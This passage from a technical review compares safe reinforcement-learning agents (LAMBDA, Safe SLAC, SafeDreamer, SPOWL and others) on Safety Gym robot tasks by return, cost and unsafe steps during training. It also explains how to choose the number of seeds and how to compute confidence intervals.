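Their model-free baselines were TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. These used Safety Gym's simulated lidar, which detects things through objects, so LAMBDA had the harder observations. It is less clear whether the baselines had the same number of steps. The learning curves compare LAMBDA with baselines trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo, but As and colleagues state that they recorded the main results for every method after one or two million steps. The scores are consistent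 with this. Each score is a return divided by that of unconstrained PPO, so LAMBDA's Doggo return of 5.9 and score of 5.4 imply a PPO return of about 1.1. In Ray and colleagues' runs of 100 million steps, PPO had learned to walk to its targets, so 1.1 looks like the result of a much shorter run.

The next table averages those scores. The second column leaves out Doggo.

| Method | Return, six tasks | Return without Doggo | Violation | Cost rate |
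|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.048 | 0.399 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.082 | 0.407 |
| CPO | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.389 | 0.642 |
| LAMBDA | 1.53 | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.466 |

LAMBDA had a higher average return than CPO only because of Doggo, where LAMBDA was the only constrained method with a positive return. CPO had a higher return on the other five tasks but exceeded the cost limit on all of them. LAMBDA's average return was much higher than those of the two Lagrangian methods, with or without Doggo.

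LAMBDA's average cost rate, though, was about 17 per cent higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's, and it had the lowest rate of the four methods only on PointGoal2. If all methods ran for the same number of steps, LAMBDA usually took more unsafe steps than the Lagrangian baselines, but it had also learned more, as the baselines had made little progress by then. Any saving in total training cost would have to come from the extra steps the baselines need to catch up. As and colleagues show that LAMBDA needs substantially fewer steps than the baselines on most tasks, but they don't report the cost the baselines incur while catching up.

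### Safe SLAC

A method without imagined rollouts can do about as well. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) train a latent model to predict the next image, reward and cost. Their agent, Safe SLAC, uses the model only to compress the image history into a compact state. A version of SAC-Lagrangian then learns from that state, using real transitions in a replay buffer. *SafeDreamer* lists Safe SLAC as a model-based method, but by the definition used here it is closer to model-free, because the predictions shape the state but are not used to plan actions or generate training data.

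Safe SLAC is therefore a useful, if imperfect, stand-in for a latent world-model agent that does not train on imagined rollouts. Hogewind and colleagues tested it on LAMBDA's six tasks, with the same image size and limit of 25, but with three seeds instead of five. They took the results for LAMBDA and the lidar-based baselines from the LAMBDA paper, so the methods in their charts do not all use the same observations or training length.

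Safe SLAC ended with a higher return than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2 it needed about 40 per cent more steps to match LAMBDA's return, but it kept improving up to 2 million steps, while LAMBDA had levelled off before 1 million. Hogewind and colleagues attribute this to LAMBDA's pessimism, which leaves part of the cost allowance unused. LAMBDA's final cost of 9.1 on that task, under a limit of 25, supports this explanation. Safe SLAC also trained faster, taking 10 hours 14 minutes for a million steps on PointGoal1, compared with 13 hours 20 minutes for LAMBDA on the same hardware.

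Safe SLAC achieved a far higher return than any other method on DoggoGoal1, but its final cost was slightly over the limit. Tripling the learning rate of the penalty weight lowered the cost but also reduced the return somewhat. The paper's main text gives the default for this learning rate as 2×10⁻⁶, while the appendix gives 2×10⁻⁴, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which is correct.

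Hogewind and colleagues first considered adjusting the penalty weight using the safety critic's estimates, as earlier work had done, but those estimates were biased enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies. They used the measured cost of real training episodes instead. LAMBDA updates its weight from predicted costs, so it depends more heavily on the accuracy of its model and critic.

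Hogewind and colleagues publish no cost rate, the most important number for comparing safety during training. Safe SLAC also begins with 60,000 steps of random actions, which should count toward its total training cost. The results suggest that imagined rollouts are not essential for a good final policy on these tasks. They don't establish whether rollouts reduce the number of unsafe steps, and the two agents also differ in their models, critics and penalty rules.

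### SafeDreamer

*SafeDreamer*, published at ICLR 2024, is designed to keep cost near zero. It builds on DreamerV3, a later and more stable Dreamer agent than the one LAMBDA extends, and comes in three variants.

- **OSRP** plans every action online. It draws 500 sequences of 15 actions, runs them through the world model and refines them over six rounds with the constrained cross-entropy method. A plan counts as safe if its predicted cost, scaled up to a whole episode, is below the limit.
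- **OSRP-Lag** uses the same planner but ranks the safe plans by long-term reward minus a penalty for long-term cost, which includes the cost critic's estimate. PID control sets the penalty weight from the cost of real episodes.
- **BSRP-Lag** does no planning when it acts. It trains a policy on imagined rollouts with a Lagrangian penalty, much as LAMBDA does, so it can choose actions quickly.

On image tasks the cost limit is 2 instead of 25. A limit of 0 would be too strict, because the model predicts a tiny cost even in safe situations. Scaled up to a full episode, these costs would make every plan look unsafe to the planner.

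The main experiments cover five image tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, four with the Point robot and one with a car, over up to 2 million steps and with five runs per task. SafeDreamer's return was similar to LAMBDA's, and its final cost was more than 90 per cent lower. LAMBDA and Safe SLAC had the same cost limit as SafeDreamer, 2, and every agent had front and rear cameras. Both baselines stopped improving at a cost above SafeDreamer's. *SafeDreamer* attributes this to their inaccurate world models, but the settings may have contributed. The rerun changed how long each agent repeats an action and used Safe SLAC's larger learning rate for the penalty weight, to which that agent is sensitive.

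The model-free baselines ran for 8 million steps, also with a cost limit of 2. SafeDreamer's return was more than twice that of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian and 20 times that of CPO, and its cost was 76 to 90 per cent lower. The listed settings describe networks for vector observations, so these baselines presumably didn't learn from images. The low limit also makes them look weaker than they usually would. Latyshev and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 2 and 25, and both return and safety were worse at 2. When they reran SafeDreamer, its cost was again very low, but with a large loss of return, and it didn't learn on DoggoGoal1 or AntGoal1.

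Two further tasks, PointGoal1 and RacecarGoal1, used vector observations. The main comparison there was with MBPPO-Lagrangian, Jayant and Bhatnagar's ensemble method. Its return stopped rising once its cost began to fall, whereas SafeDreamer improved on both at once. SafeDreamer's advantage may come partly from extra knowledge. On these tasks, it reconstructs the sensor readings from the latent state and calculates the cost from them, with a limit of zero, instead of relying on a learned cost predictor. This requires knowing beforehand how sensor readings relate to danger, which may be realistic for a robot with a distance sensor but not for every kind of harm.

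Exact final results are available for two other image tasks. On FormulaOne, a racetrack with barriers in Safety-Gymnasium, BSRP-Lag had a return of 25.3 and a cost of 0.43, while DreamerV3, which ignores cost, had a return of 32.2 and a cost of 56.4. BSRP-Lag's return was therefore about a fifth lower. On Car-Racing, the returns were nearly equal, at 763 for BSRP-Lag and 775 for DreamerV3, while the costs were 0.04 and 580.

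### The cost paid before cost reaches zero

SafeDreamer's near-zero cost is for its policy at the end of training. On FormulaOne, cost came close to zero only after 1.5 million steps. If cost had averaged just 10 per 1,000 steps before that point, the agent would have taken 15,000 unsafe steps.

*SafeDreamer* defines the cost rate in the same way as Ray and colleagues but shows it only as curves, without exact training totals. Its only precise comparison is between its own variants, where OSRP-Lag's cost rate was 33 per cent lower than OSRP's and 30 per cent lower than BSRP-Lag's. The first difference isolates the effect of penalising long-term cost, since the two planners are otherwise the same. The second suggests that checking each action in the model just before taking it prevents some violations that a trained policy alone would commit. A planner can use what the model has learned immediately,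 without waiting for the policy to change over many updates.

The model can also serve as a shield during training, overriding a risky action before the robot carries it out. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) tests this on PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1 with image observations, and plots cumulative violations throughout training. The shielded agents committed far fewer violations than the baseline. However, one of the three versions appeared to diverge in longer runs, so good results in a short run may not last.

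### What the ablations show about the model

The most informative ablation of a latent world model is in *SafeDreamer*, which removed the training signal for reconstructing images on PointGoal1. Return then rose more slowly and cost did not fall, probably because reward and cost alone provide little training signal for representing hazards. Reward depends on the goal, and most steps have no cost, so a hazard the robot hasn't touched affects neither. Reconstruction forces the model to encode everything in view, including hazards.

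Enlarging the random part of the latent state also lowered cost on PointGoal2, a task with many obstacles. A small state may have room for the goal but not for every hazard around it. Giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost predictor helped lower cost on both PointGoal1 and PointGoal2. LAMBDA also uses this weighting.

An accurate model is still not enough if the agent looks only a few steps ahead. One of SafeDreamer's baselines planned 15 steps ahead using the real simulator, in effect a perfect model, but had no cost critic. It struggled to stay safe on PointGoal2 and PointButton1, where obstacles are dense or moving. To save computing time, it compared only 150 plans per round, which may also have hurt its performance. As and colleagues found something similar for reward when they gave LAMBDA's world model to a planner like that of Liu and colleagues, with no critics. The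 planner did considerably worse than LAMBDA. When the goal was out of view, LAMBDA typically turned on the spot until it appeared. The planner often failed to find the goal, probably because turning earns no reward within a short plan.

To test whether LAMBDA's high estimates matter, As and colleagues also replaced them with an average over the five sampled models. The resulting agent was less safe, earned less reward, and failed to learn PointButton1. Because the replacement changed both the reward and cost estimates, the test doesn't show which one made the difference. *ActSafe* (2024) tests pessimism about cost separately, by comparing total cost during exploration on pendulum and cart-pole tasks with and without an allowance for the model's uncertainty. It concludes that the allowance is necessary. However, those two tasks used a simpler statistical model of the state than the recurrent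 state-space model ActSafe uses for its Safety Gym image tasks.

LAMBDA without its cost term earned no more return than the full version on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1. The full version finished those tasks within the cost limit of 25, so the limit seems to have been loose enough to allow the behaviour these agents could learn.

The clearest failure is on PointPush1, which neither LAMBDA nor Safe SLAC learned because the box the robot pushes blocks its camera. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. An agent's latent state can preserve the goal's position only if the robot has already seen the goal. The blocked view also makes it unfair to compare image-based agents with lidar-based ones on this task, since the simulated lidar detects objects through the box. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by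 giving the agent extra information during training that it won't have afterwards. A simulator can provide this easily, but training on a real robot would require additional sensors.

### Models that separate objects

Giving each object its own place in the latent state might keep the state from leaving out hazards. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) introduces STICA, an agent that learns without labels to divide each image into five "slots" representing separate objects, with the unchanging background kept apart. A Transformer, a network that relates each item in a set to the others, predicts how the slots will change. The policy and value networks estimate which slots matter for the task and give those slots more weight.

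The STICA experiments used eight Safety Gym tasks with 64 by 64 pixel images as input, and three runs each. The listed settings give 100,000 environment steps, a tenth as many as in LAMBDA's shortest runs. The table shows average returns on four of the tasks and the mean over all eight. TWM is a Transformer world model without object slots, and TD-MPC2 is a latent-model planner that doesn't reconstruct images.

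| Method | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 | CarGoal1 | CarButton1 | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| TD-MPC2 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| TWM | 9.9 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| DreamerV3 | 19.1 | 4.0 | 16.3 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| STICA | 13.6 | 11.5 | 17.1 | 9.7 | 12.4 |

STICA did best on the Button tasks, where the robot has to distinguish the right button from several others and avoid moving obstacles. DreamerV3 was clearly better on PointGoal1, which has fewer kinds of objects. TD-MPC2's poor results are consistent with reconstruction being important, but the version tested had 5 million parameters compared with DreamerV3's 50 million, so size could also explain them.

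In ablations on the two level 1 Button tasks, adding object slots to the world model alone gave only a marginal improvement over TWM. Most of STICA's gain came from policy and value networks that work on separate objects, and especially from the mechanism that directs their attention. STICA also takes a long time to train, about five days on one A100 graphics processor.

None of the agents in this comparison had a cost limit, and Nishimoto and Matsubara report only return, so the results don't show whether separating objects reduces violations. STICA's value network attended almost exclusively to the goal and not to the obstacles, which makes sense because the agent was not penalized for hitting hazards. A safe version would need at least a cost predictor and a cost critic, and five slots may be too few for a level 2 layout in which many hazards are visible at once.

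## Comparing both families at an equal number of steps

Training every agent for the same number of real steps prevents model-free agents from making up for slow learning with longer runs, and model-based agents from stopping while they are ahead. Latyshev and colleagues gave every method five million steps on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with vector observations. Their own model-based agent, SPOWL, had the highest return of the constrained methods on six of the seven tasks and ended with a cost of 5.4 or less on all seven. However, TD-MPC2, a model-based agent that ignores cost, had the most violations during training.

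### How SPOWL chooses an action

SPOWL (Safe Planning and pOlicy Optimization via World model Learning) uses the latent world model from TD-MPC2, which predicts immediate and long-term reward. It adds ensembles of networks that predict immediate and long-term cost.

Neither agent reconstructs the sensor readings. When Latyshev and colleagues added a reconstruction network to SPOWL, return fell considerably and safety did not improve. In SafeDreamer's ablation with camera images, however, cost stopped falling when reconstruction was removed. The results probably differ because lidar readings already give the distance to each hazard, whereas an agent that receives pixels must first learn to recognize hazards.

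SPOWL also trains a safe policy with an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a second penalty to the usual weighted one. The second penalty grows with the square of the violation, and its coefficient never decreases during training. The method targets a predicted long-term cost of 0.1.

At each step, a planner looks three steps ahead. It runs two sets of action sequences through the model, one suggested by the policy and one drawn at random, and works out the average predicted return and cost of the policy's own suggestions. A sequence passes if it does at least as well as both averages. The standard therefore moves with the policy: it is lenient while the policy is clumsy and becomes strict as the policy improves. The planner refines the sequences that pass over several rounds and proposes a first action, a_plan. The robot carries out that action only if

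$$\hat Q(z,a_{\text{plan}})\ge \hat Q(z,a_\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad \hat Q_c(z,a_{\text{plan}})\le \hat Q_c(z,a_\pi)$$

where z is the latent state, a_π is the policy's action, and Q̂ and Q̂_c are the predicted long-term reward and cost. Otherwise, it carries out the policy's action.

Suppose the policy would take a wide path around a hazard and the planner finds a tighter turn. The robot takes the tighter turn only if the cost networks rate it as no more dangerous than the wide path, however much time it would save. In tests of this switch between policy and planner, the planner supplied more than 60 per cent of actions.

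In those tests, the contributions of planning and the policy also varied by task. On PointGoal1, planning alone improved return because the robot's movements are easy to predict, but it raised the cost rate. Unsafe steps are rare in the data, so the model learned to predict cost more slowly than movement. On PointPush1, planning lowered the cost rate because the model could predict when pushing the box would become unsafe. On DoggoGoal1, the policy alone learned much faster than planning alone, which caught up only near the end of training.

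### Results after five million steps

The table covers four of the seven tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CVPO all had a cost limit of 25. Of these three, only CVPO reuses stored data.

| Task | Measure | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Return | 26.9 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.5 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| | Final cost | 1.5 | 52.3 | 10.3 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 22.9 |
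| | Cost rate | 0.0133 | 0.0515 | 0.0160 | 0.0361 | 0.0275 | 0.0296 |
| PointGoal2 | Return | 13.7 | 27.4 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| | Final cost | 4.8 | 179.0 | 0 | 33.7 | 26.1 | 22.6 |
| | Cost rate | 0.0280 | 0.1641 | 0.0221 | 0.0570 | 0.0354 | 0.0391 |
| PointButton1 | Return | 10.0 | 33.4 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| | Final cost | 5.4 | 103.3 | 0.3 | 33.6 | 22.8 | 53.6 |
| | Cost rate | 0.0269 | 0.1219 | 0.0159 | 0.0392 | 0.0336 | 0.0358 |
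| DoggoGoal1 | Return | 19.0 | 27.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Final cost | 0.3 | 72.6 | 0 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | Cost rate | 0.0286 | 0.0659 | 0.0260 | 0.0376 | 0.0224 | 0.0332 |

TD-MPC2 had both the highest return and the highest cost rate on all seven tasks. A good model lets an agent learn a task quickly, and a skilled agent that isn't penalized for entering hazards drives through them often. On PointGoal2, its average training episode had a cost of 164, almost three times that of PPO-Lagrangian, which had the highest cost of the constrained methods.

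Because SPOWL and TD-MPC2 share most of their world model, the gap between their returns shows roughly how much return is lost to safety. SPOWL kept 98 per cent of TD-MPC2's return on PointGoal1, about two-thirds on DoggoGoal1, half on PointGoal2 and less than a third on PointButton1. Going around one hazard takes little extra time, but in a crowded layout with moving obstacles, the safe route may be long or temporarily unavailable.

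SPOWL had a lower cost rate than all three model-free methods on every task except DoggoGoal1. On the other six tasks, its rate was 20 to 60 per cent below that of the model-free method with the lowest rate. The difference was smallest on PointGoal2 and PointButton1, where that method was CPO, which had barely learned either task.

On-policy methods usually train for ten million steps, but stopping at five million made little difference to their returns on PointGoal1. PPO-Lagrangian reached 14.5 and CPO 19.2 in this comparison, close to the 13.0 and 20.5 that OmniSafe published for ten million steps.

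### Unsafe steps on PointGoal1

Every run lasted five million steps, so multiplying a method's cost rate by five million gives its total training cost. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this total is also the number of unsafe steps.

| Method | Learned model | Average cost per training episode | Unsafe steps in 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | yes | 13.3 | 66,500 |
| SafeDreamer | yes | 16.0 | 80,000 |
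| CPO | no | 27.5 | 137,500 |
| CVPO | no | 29.6 | 148,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | no | 36.1 | 180,500 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 51.5 | 257,500 |

SPOWL took fewer than half as many unsafe steps as CPO and about a quarter as many as TD-MPC2. The two model-based agents with a safety objective took the fewest unsafe steps, while TD-MPC2, which has no safety objective, took the most, more even than PPO-Lagrangian. A learned model alone does not prevent violations, as OmniSafe's results for PETS also show.

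SPOWL's lead is partly due to its target being close to zero, while CPO had a limit of 25. That limit allows 125,000 unsafe steps in five million, and CPO exceeded it by only 10 per cent. However, a stricter limit did not close the gap on PointGoal1, where PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 had a cost rate of 0.0222, still well above SPOWL's, and its return fell to 8.5.

SPOWL's final policy had a cost of 1.5 per episode. At that rate, five million steps would contain 7,500 unsafe steps, so about 59,000 of the 66,500 unsafe steps in training occurred because earlier policies were less safe. An agent would reach the same total if it behaved like TD-MPC2 for the first 1.2 million steps and like the finished SPOWL for the remaining 3.8 million. The real decline was presumably more gradual, but the owner of a robot trained this way would still have faced a similar number of unsafe steps.

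The same calculation gives a worse result on DoggoGoal1, where SPOWL took about 143,000 unsafe steps. Its final policy, at 0.3 unsafe steps per episode, would have taken 1,500. On four of the seven tasks, SPOWL's average training episode had a cost above 25, the limit the model-free baselines were supposed to meet. Latyshev and colleagues call the violations early in training the method's most notable limitation.

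An average over five million steps is also a poor guide to a shorter run. If most of SPOWL's violations came in the first million steps, its lead over CPO at that point could have been much smaller, or absent. Comparing totals at one, two and five million steps would show whether it was.

### Why the methods have no simple ranking

On DoggoGoal1, CPO had a lower cost rate than SPOWL, with 112,000 unsafe steps compared to 143,000, but it never learned the task. SPOWL learned to complete the task almost without touching a hazard.

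Latyshev and colleagues' table shows a return of zero for every model-free method on DoggoGoal1 and at most 5.1 on AntGoal1, where SPOWL reached 38.9. In their discussion, however, they say that model-free algorithms successfully learn both tasks.

SafeDreamer had a lower cost rate than SPOWL on five of the seven tasks, but its return was only 0.1 on PointButton1 and 1.1 on DoggoGoal1. Its caution didn't always prevent learning, since on PointPush1 it reached a return of 12.5 with the lowest cost rate of any method. Its failure on AntGoal1 was due to its software rather than to world models, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps before it can collect data, and episodes on that task may end sooner.

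CVPO matched SPOWL's return on PointButton1 (10.1 against 10.0), but its final cost was ten times as high. The difference during training was far smaller, with about 179,000 unsafe steps for CVPO and about 134,500 for SPOWL, a quarter fewer. SPOWL's finished policy is clearly the better choice, but its improvement in safety during training was modest, and the final costs alone would badly overstate it.

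The comparison may also favor SPOWL, because the people who ran it developed that method. They presumably know how to get the best results from SPOWL, and had less reason to spend weeks tuning CVPO.

### Whether the model or the stored data made the difference

SPOWL plans with a model and also learns from a replay buffer. CVPO uses a replay buffer but no model, so it is the most informative baseline in the table, though its results elsewhere are much better. *SGPC*, from November 2026, trains off-policy methods for three million steps on some of the same tasks, with a limit of 25 and five seeds. In the table below, the five-million-step runs come from the SPOWL study and the three-million-step runs come from *SGPC*.

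| Method | Steps | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 cost | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | 5 million | 26.9 | 1.5 | 31.3 | 1.0 |
| CVPO | 5 million | 15.3 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 34.8 |
| CVPO | 3 million | 26.8 | 24.9 | 34.3 | 23.5 |
| SAC with PID | 3 million | 26.2 | 26.5 | 34.8 | 23.1 |
| SAC-SGPC | 3 million | 25.6 | 12.6 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| CPO | 5 million | 19.2 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 25.6 |
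| CPO | 3 million | 7.1 | 19.4 | 12.1 | 29.6 |

CPO did worse with fewer steps, as expected. CVPO did far better with fewer steps, which training length can't explain. If the later figures better reflect what CVPO can do, most of SPOWL's lead in return over model-free methods on these two tasks disappears. The comparison within *SGPC* also suggests a smaller lead. At three million steps, the five established off-policy methods had PointGoal1 returns between 20.6 and 26.8, while the two on-policy methods, CPO and the related CUP, had 7.1 and 9.9. Reusing data accounts for this large jump without a learned model of the environment.

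SPOWL still has a much lower final cost, but its cost target was also lower. With a cost limit of 5, TD3 with PID control reached a return of 22.8 on PointGoal1 at a cost of 3.4. SPOWL does better on both return and cost, but by a much smaller margin than in its own study.

The method *SGPC* is named after is also model-free, although it samples and scores candidate actions as a planner does. While training the policy on a stored state, it tries up to 63 small random changes to the policy's action and scores each one with the cost network. It then pulls the policy towards the candidate with the best balance between a small change and a low predicted violation. The robot always follows the policy. The weight on this pull can increase but never decreases, so the pull is no weaker when the policy drifts back towards the limit. With Soft Actor-Critic as the base, this method cut the final PointGoal1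 cost from 21.3 to 12.6 and raised the return from 20.6 to 25.6.

These figures come from two laboratories that used different code and partly different tasks. The robots in *SGPC* read 90 lidar values for each type of object, where the standard setting is 16. On PointButton1, the gap between the studies is too large to attribute to the methods alone. Every off-policy method in *SGPC* had a return between 29 and 36, about the same as TD-MPC2 when it ignored cost. The paper lists only two gremlins and the wrong buttons as dangers in that task, so its version may be easier.

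*SGPC* does not report cost rates either. It plots the cost of test episodes during training, which leaves out any extra risk from exploration. An off-policy agent that kept exactly to a cost limit of 25 for three million steps would take 75,000 unsafe steps, not far above SPOWL's 66,500 in five million. A fair test of SPOWL would have to measure whether CVPO comes close to that figure.

Other recent comparisons at equal steps leave out model-based methods. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* plots return and cost against environment steps on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but all its baselines are model-free. Tomilin and colleagues list model-based methods as future work for their CRAX benchmark.

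### A hierarchical agent from 2026

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents a second model-based agent, ITES, and compares it with both families. ITES uses two policies. On Safety Gym tasks, the upper policy picks a nearby subgoal every ten steps, and the lower policy moves the robot there. A classifier estimates whether a position is safe, and its estimates steer the upper policy away from subgoals in or near hazards.

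The path to a safe subgoal can still be dangerous, for instance if the robot gathers too much speed. To train the lower policy, ITES therefore simulates between one and nine steps with an ensemble dynamics model and applies the classifier to the robot's final simulated position. Checking every simulated position instead made training less stable and the agent less safe.

The cost limit was 40. ITES reached a return of 19.6 at a cost of 32.8 on PointGoal1, and a return of 18.3 at a cost of 21.7 on CarGoal1. These were the highest returns of any method in the table on each task. This apparent second win for model-based methods adds little to the first.

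- The SafeDreamer figures are identical to those in the SPOWL study, which has the same three authors.
- The figures for PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on these two tasks agree with OmniSafe's published results, down to the standard deviations. OmniSafe obtained those after ten million steps with a limit of 25.
- SPOWL is missing from the table, although its published return was higher and its cost far lower on both tasks.

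Gorbov and colleagues don't report how many steps ITES took on Safety Gym, so it's unclear whether ITES learned from less experience than the methods it beat.

The more useful baseline for ITES is HRAC-LAG, a model-free agent with the same two-level design and a Lagrangian penalty on the upper policy. On a maze task with a four-legged robot, the two agents succeeded about equally often, and ITES had 42 per cent less cost. On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, ITES was again safer with a similar success rate. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the dynamics model than anything in the SPOWL table, but ITES also adds the safety classifier, which may account for some of the difference.

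Removing the upper policy and keeping the model made the agent much less safe on PointGoal1. The remaining policy could check only ten steps ahead, because the model's predictions diverged in longer simulations. When the upper policy sets subgoals ten steps away, checking ten steps ahead covers the whole path to each subgoal.

Gorbov and colleagues also ran a version of PointGoal1 that gives a reward only when the robot reaches the goal. MBPPO-Lagrangian, the ensemble method that trains PPO-Lagrangian on simulated data, had a return of 6.2 at a cost of 34.1. Ordinary PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 6.9 at a cost of 32.6, so the model did not visibly help, even though the model-based version used the true positions of obstacles instead of lidar. SafeDreamer had a return of only 0.5. Gorbov and colleagues attribute this to a reward predictor trained on data in which rewards were very rare, the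 same imbalance that slows the learning of cost.

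## Choosing the number of seeds

Most figures in these comparisons are averages over three to five training runs. That is enough to reveal a very large difference, like the gap in final cost between PETS and SafeLOOP, but usually not enough to show whether a method with an average cost near the limit meets it, or how often training fails altogether. Ten seeds per method and task is a sensible minimum for a main result.

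### Why runs of the same algorithm differ

A seed fixes the initial weights of the networks, the layouts the robot encounters and the random part of its actions. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that hardware and software also cause variation, because some GPU calculations give slightly different results each time, even with the same seed.

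Small differences between runs grow because an agent produces its own training data. If the first layouts in a run are crowded with hazards, the robot may stop moving and therefore learning, as Doggo probably did. If the layouts are open, it can learn to reach goals before the penalty becomes large. A model-based agent also depends on luck in its first random steps. If the robot doesn't touch a hazard during them, its first cost predictor has no examples of danger to learn from.

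Some runs never learn the task. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to evolve learning algorithms, gives an example from MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. Each run either solved the task, with a return of about −130, or failed, with a return of exactly −200. One set of three seeds included two failures and averaged −178.6. Over ten seeds, the same algorithm succeeded eight times and averaged −144.9.

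### The CRAX seed study

Tomilin and colleagues measured how much extra seeds reduce the uncertainty of results in safe reinforcement learning. They trained all eight methods from their main comparison on the easiest level of each of the eight tasks, with 20 seeds per method and task, for a total of 1,280 runs. For each number of seeds, they calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average final score and expressed its half-width as a percentage of that average. Across all methods and tasks, and both reward and cost, the half-width was about 90 per cent at two seeds, 40 per cent at three and 22 per cent at five, and it shrank more slowly with further seeds.

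Even a half-width of 22 per cent is large when a method's cost is close to the limit. A measured cost of 22 would have an interval from about 17 to 27, so the method may or may not meet a limit of 25. For the whole interval to lie under the limit, the measured cost would have to be about 20 or lower.

Results from three seeds can also look more precise than they are. On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first three runs happened to be similar. The width of an interval depends on the spread of the runs in the sample, so it doesn't account for kinds of results missing from that sample. If one run in five fails with a return of 0 and the others all return about 20, about half of all three-seed experiments will include no failures. Their average will be about 20 with a tiny interval, although the true average is about 16.

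On the hardest tasks, the half-width of the confidence interval was still about 30 per cent of the average at 20 seeds, because some runs failed to learn a useful policy. On Point Goal and Point Circle, it was only about 5 per cent at ten seeds. Extra seeds give a better estimate of how often runs fail, but they don't reduce the variation between runs. If 30 per cent of runs have zero return and the rest all have the same return, the half-width at 20 seeds is about 31 per cent of the average.

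The study covers only model-free methods, in runs of 500 million steps, so its percentages may not carry over to model-based agents that train for one million. The variation reported for those agents differs widely. In OmniSafe's PointGoal1 results, it is ±0.05 in return for CCE and ±8.62 for CAP. Measuring precision as a percentage of the average also works poorly for agents with almost no cost. SafeLOOP's cost is 0.04 ± 0.07. If the ± is a standard deviation over five seeds, the confidence interval has a half-width of more than 200 per cent of the average, yet the whole interval is far below the limit of 1.

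### Calculating an interval from a few runs

*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes two numbers that papers often print in the same way. The standard deviation describes how much single runs differ, while the confidence interval describes how uncertain their average is. For n runs with average x̄ and standard deviation s, the small-sample interval is

$$\bar x \;\pm\; t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

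where t is a factor from Student's t-distribution that allows for the uncertainty in s itself. Many papers use 1.96 in place of t, which is accurate only for large samples. If run results follow a bell curve, the interval with 1.96 contains the true average about 81 per cent of the time at three seeds and 88 per cent at five, instead of 95.

The second column of the table below gives t/√n, the multiplier for the standard deviation. The third gives the chance of seeing no failures when one run in five fails on average.

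| Seeds | Multiplier | Chance of missing a one-in-five failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1% |

CCE's cost on PointGoal1 in OmniSafe's results was 1.87 ± 1.27, with a cost limit of 1. If 1.27 is the standard deviation over five seeds, the half-width is 1.24 × 1.27, or about 1.6, and the interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 3.4. The data therefore can't say whether CCE meets the limit. With the same average and standard deviation, it would take eleven seeds to put the whole interval above 1. RCE's cost of 2.46 ± 0.58 gives an interval from 1.7 to 3.2, so RCE does appear to break the limit. CAP's 0.64 ± 0.77 looks feasible, but its interval reaches 1.6. (The lower end is negative, which is impossible for a cost and shows that the bell curve is a rough approximation here.)

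A comparison between two methods needs an interval for the difference between them. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds in advance from the size of difference that matters. A common approximation is

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference between one run of each method. This n gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Suppose total training cost has a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the baseline's average for both methods, and the runs are independent. Detecting a reduction by half then takes about six seeds per method, while detecting a reduction by a quarter takes about 23.

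### What the ± in OmniSafe's tables means

The page with the CCE result doesn't define its ±. In the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues describe the figures in a different table as means and standard deviations from "10 assessment iterations encompassing multiple random seeds". Those standard deviations could be across runs, rounds of testing, or both.

The ± probably means different things in the on-policy and model-based tables. OmniSafe's on-policy page gives FOCOPS a CarGoal1 cost of 31.7 ± 93.5. Five runs with that average could have a standard deviation of at most 71, which would require four runs with no cost and a fifth with 158. The ± must therefore cover more than five values, probably test results from all the runs together. In the model-based table, CCE's return is 24.98 ± 0.05. Single episodes with random layouts would hardly agree so closely, so the ± there is more likely calculated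 from averages of whole runs.

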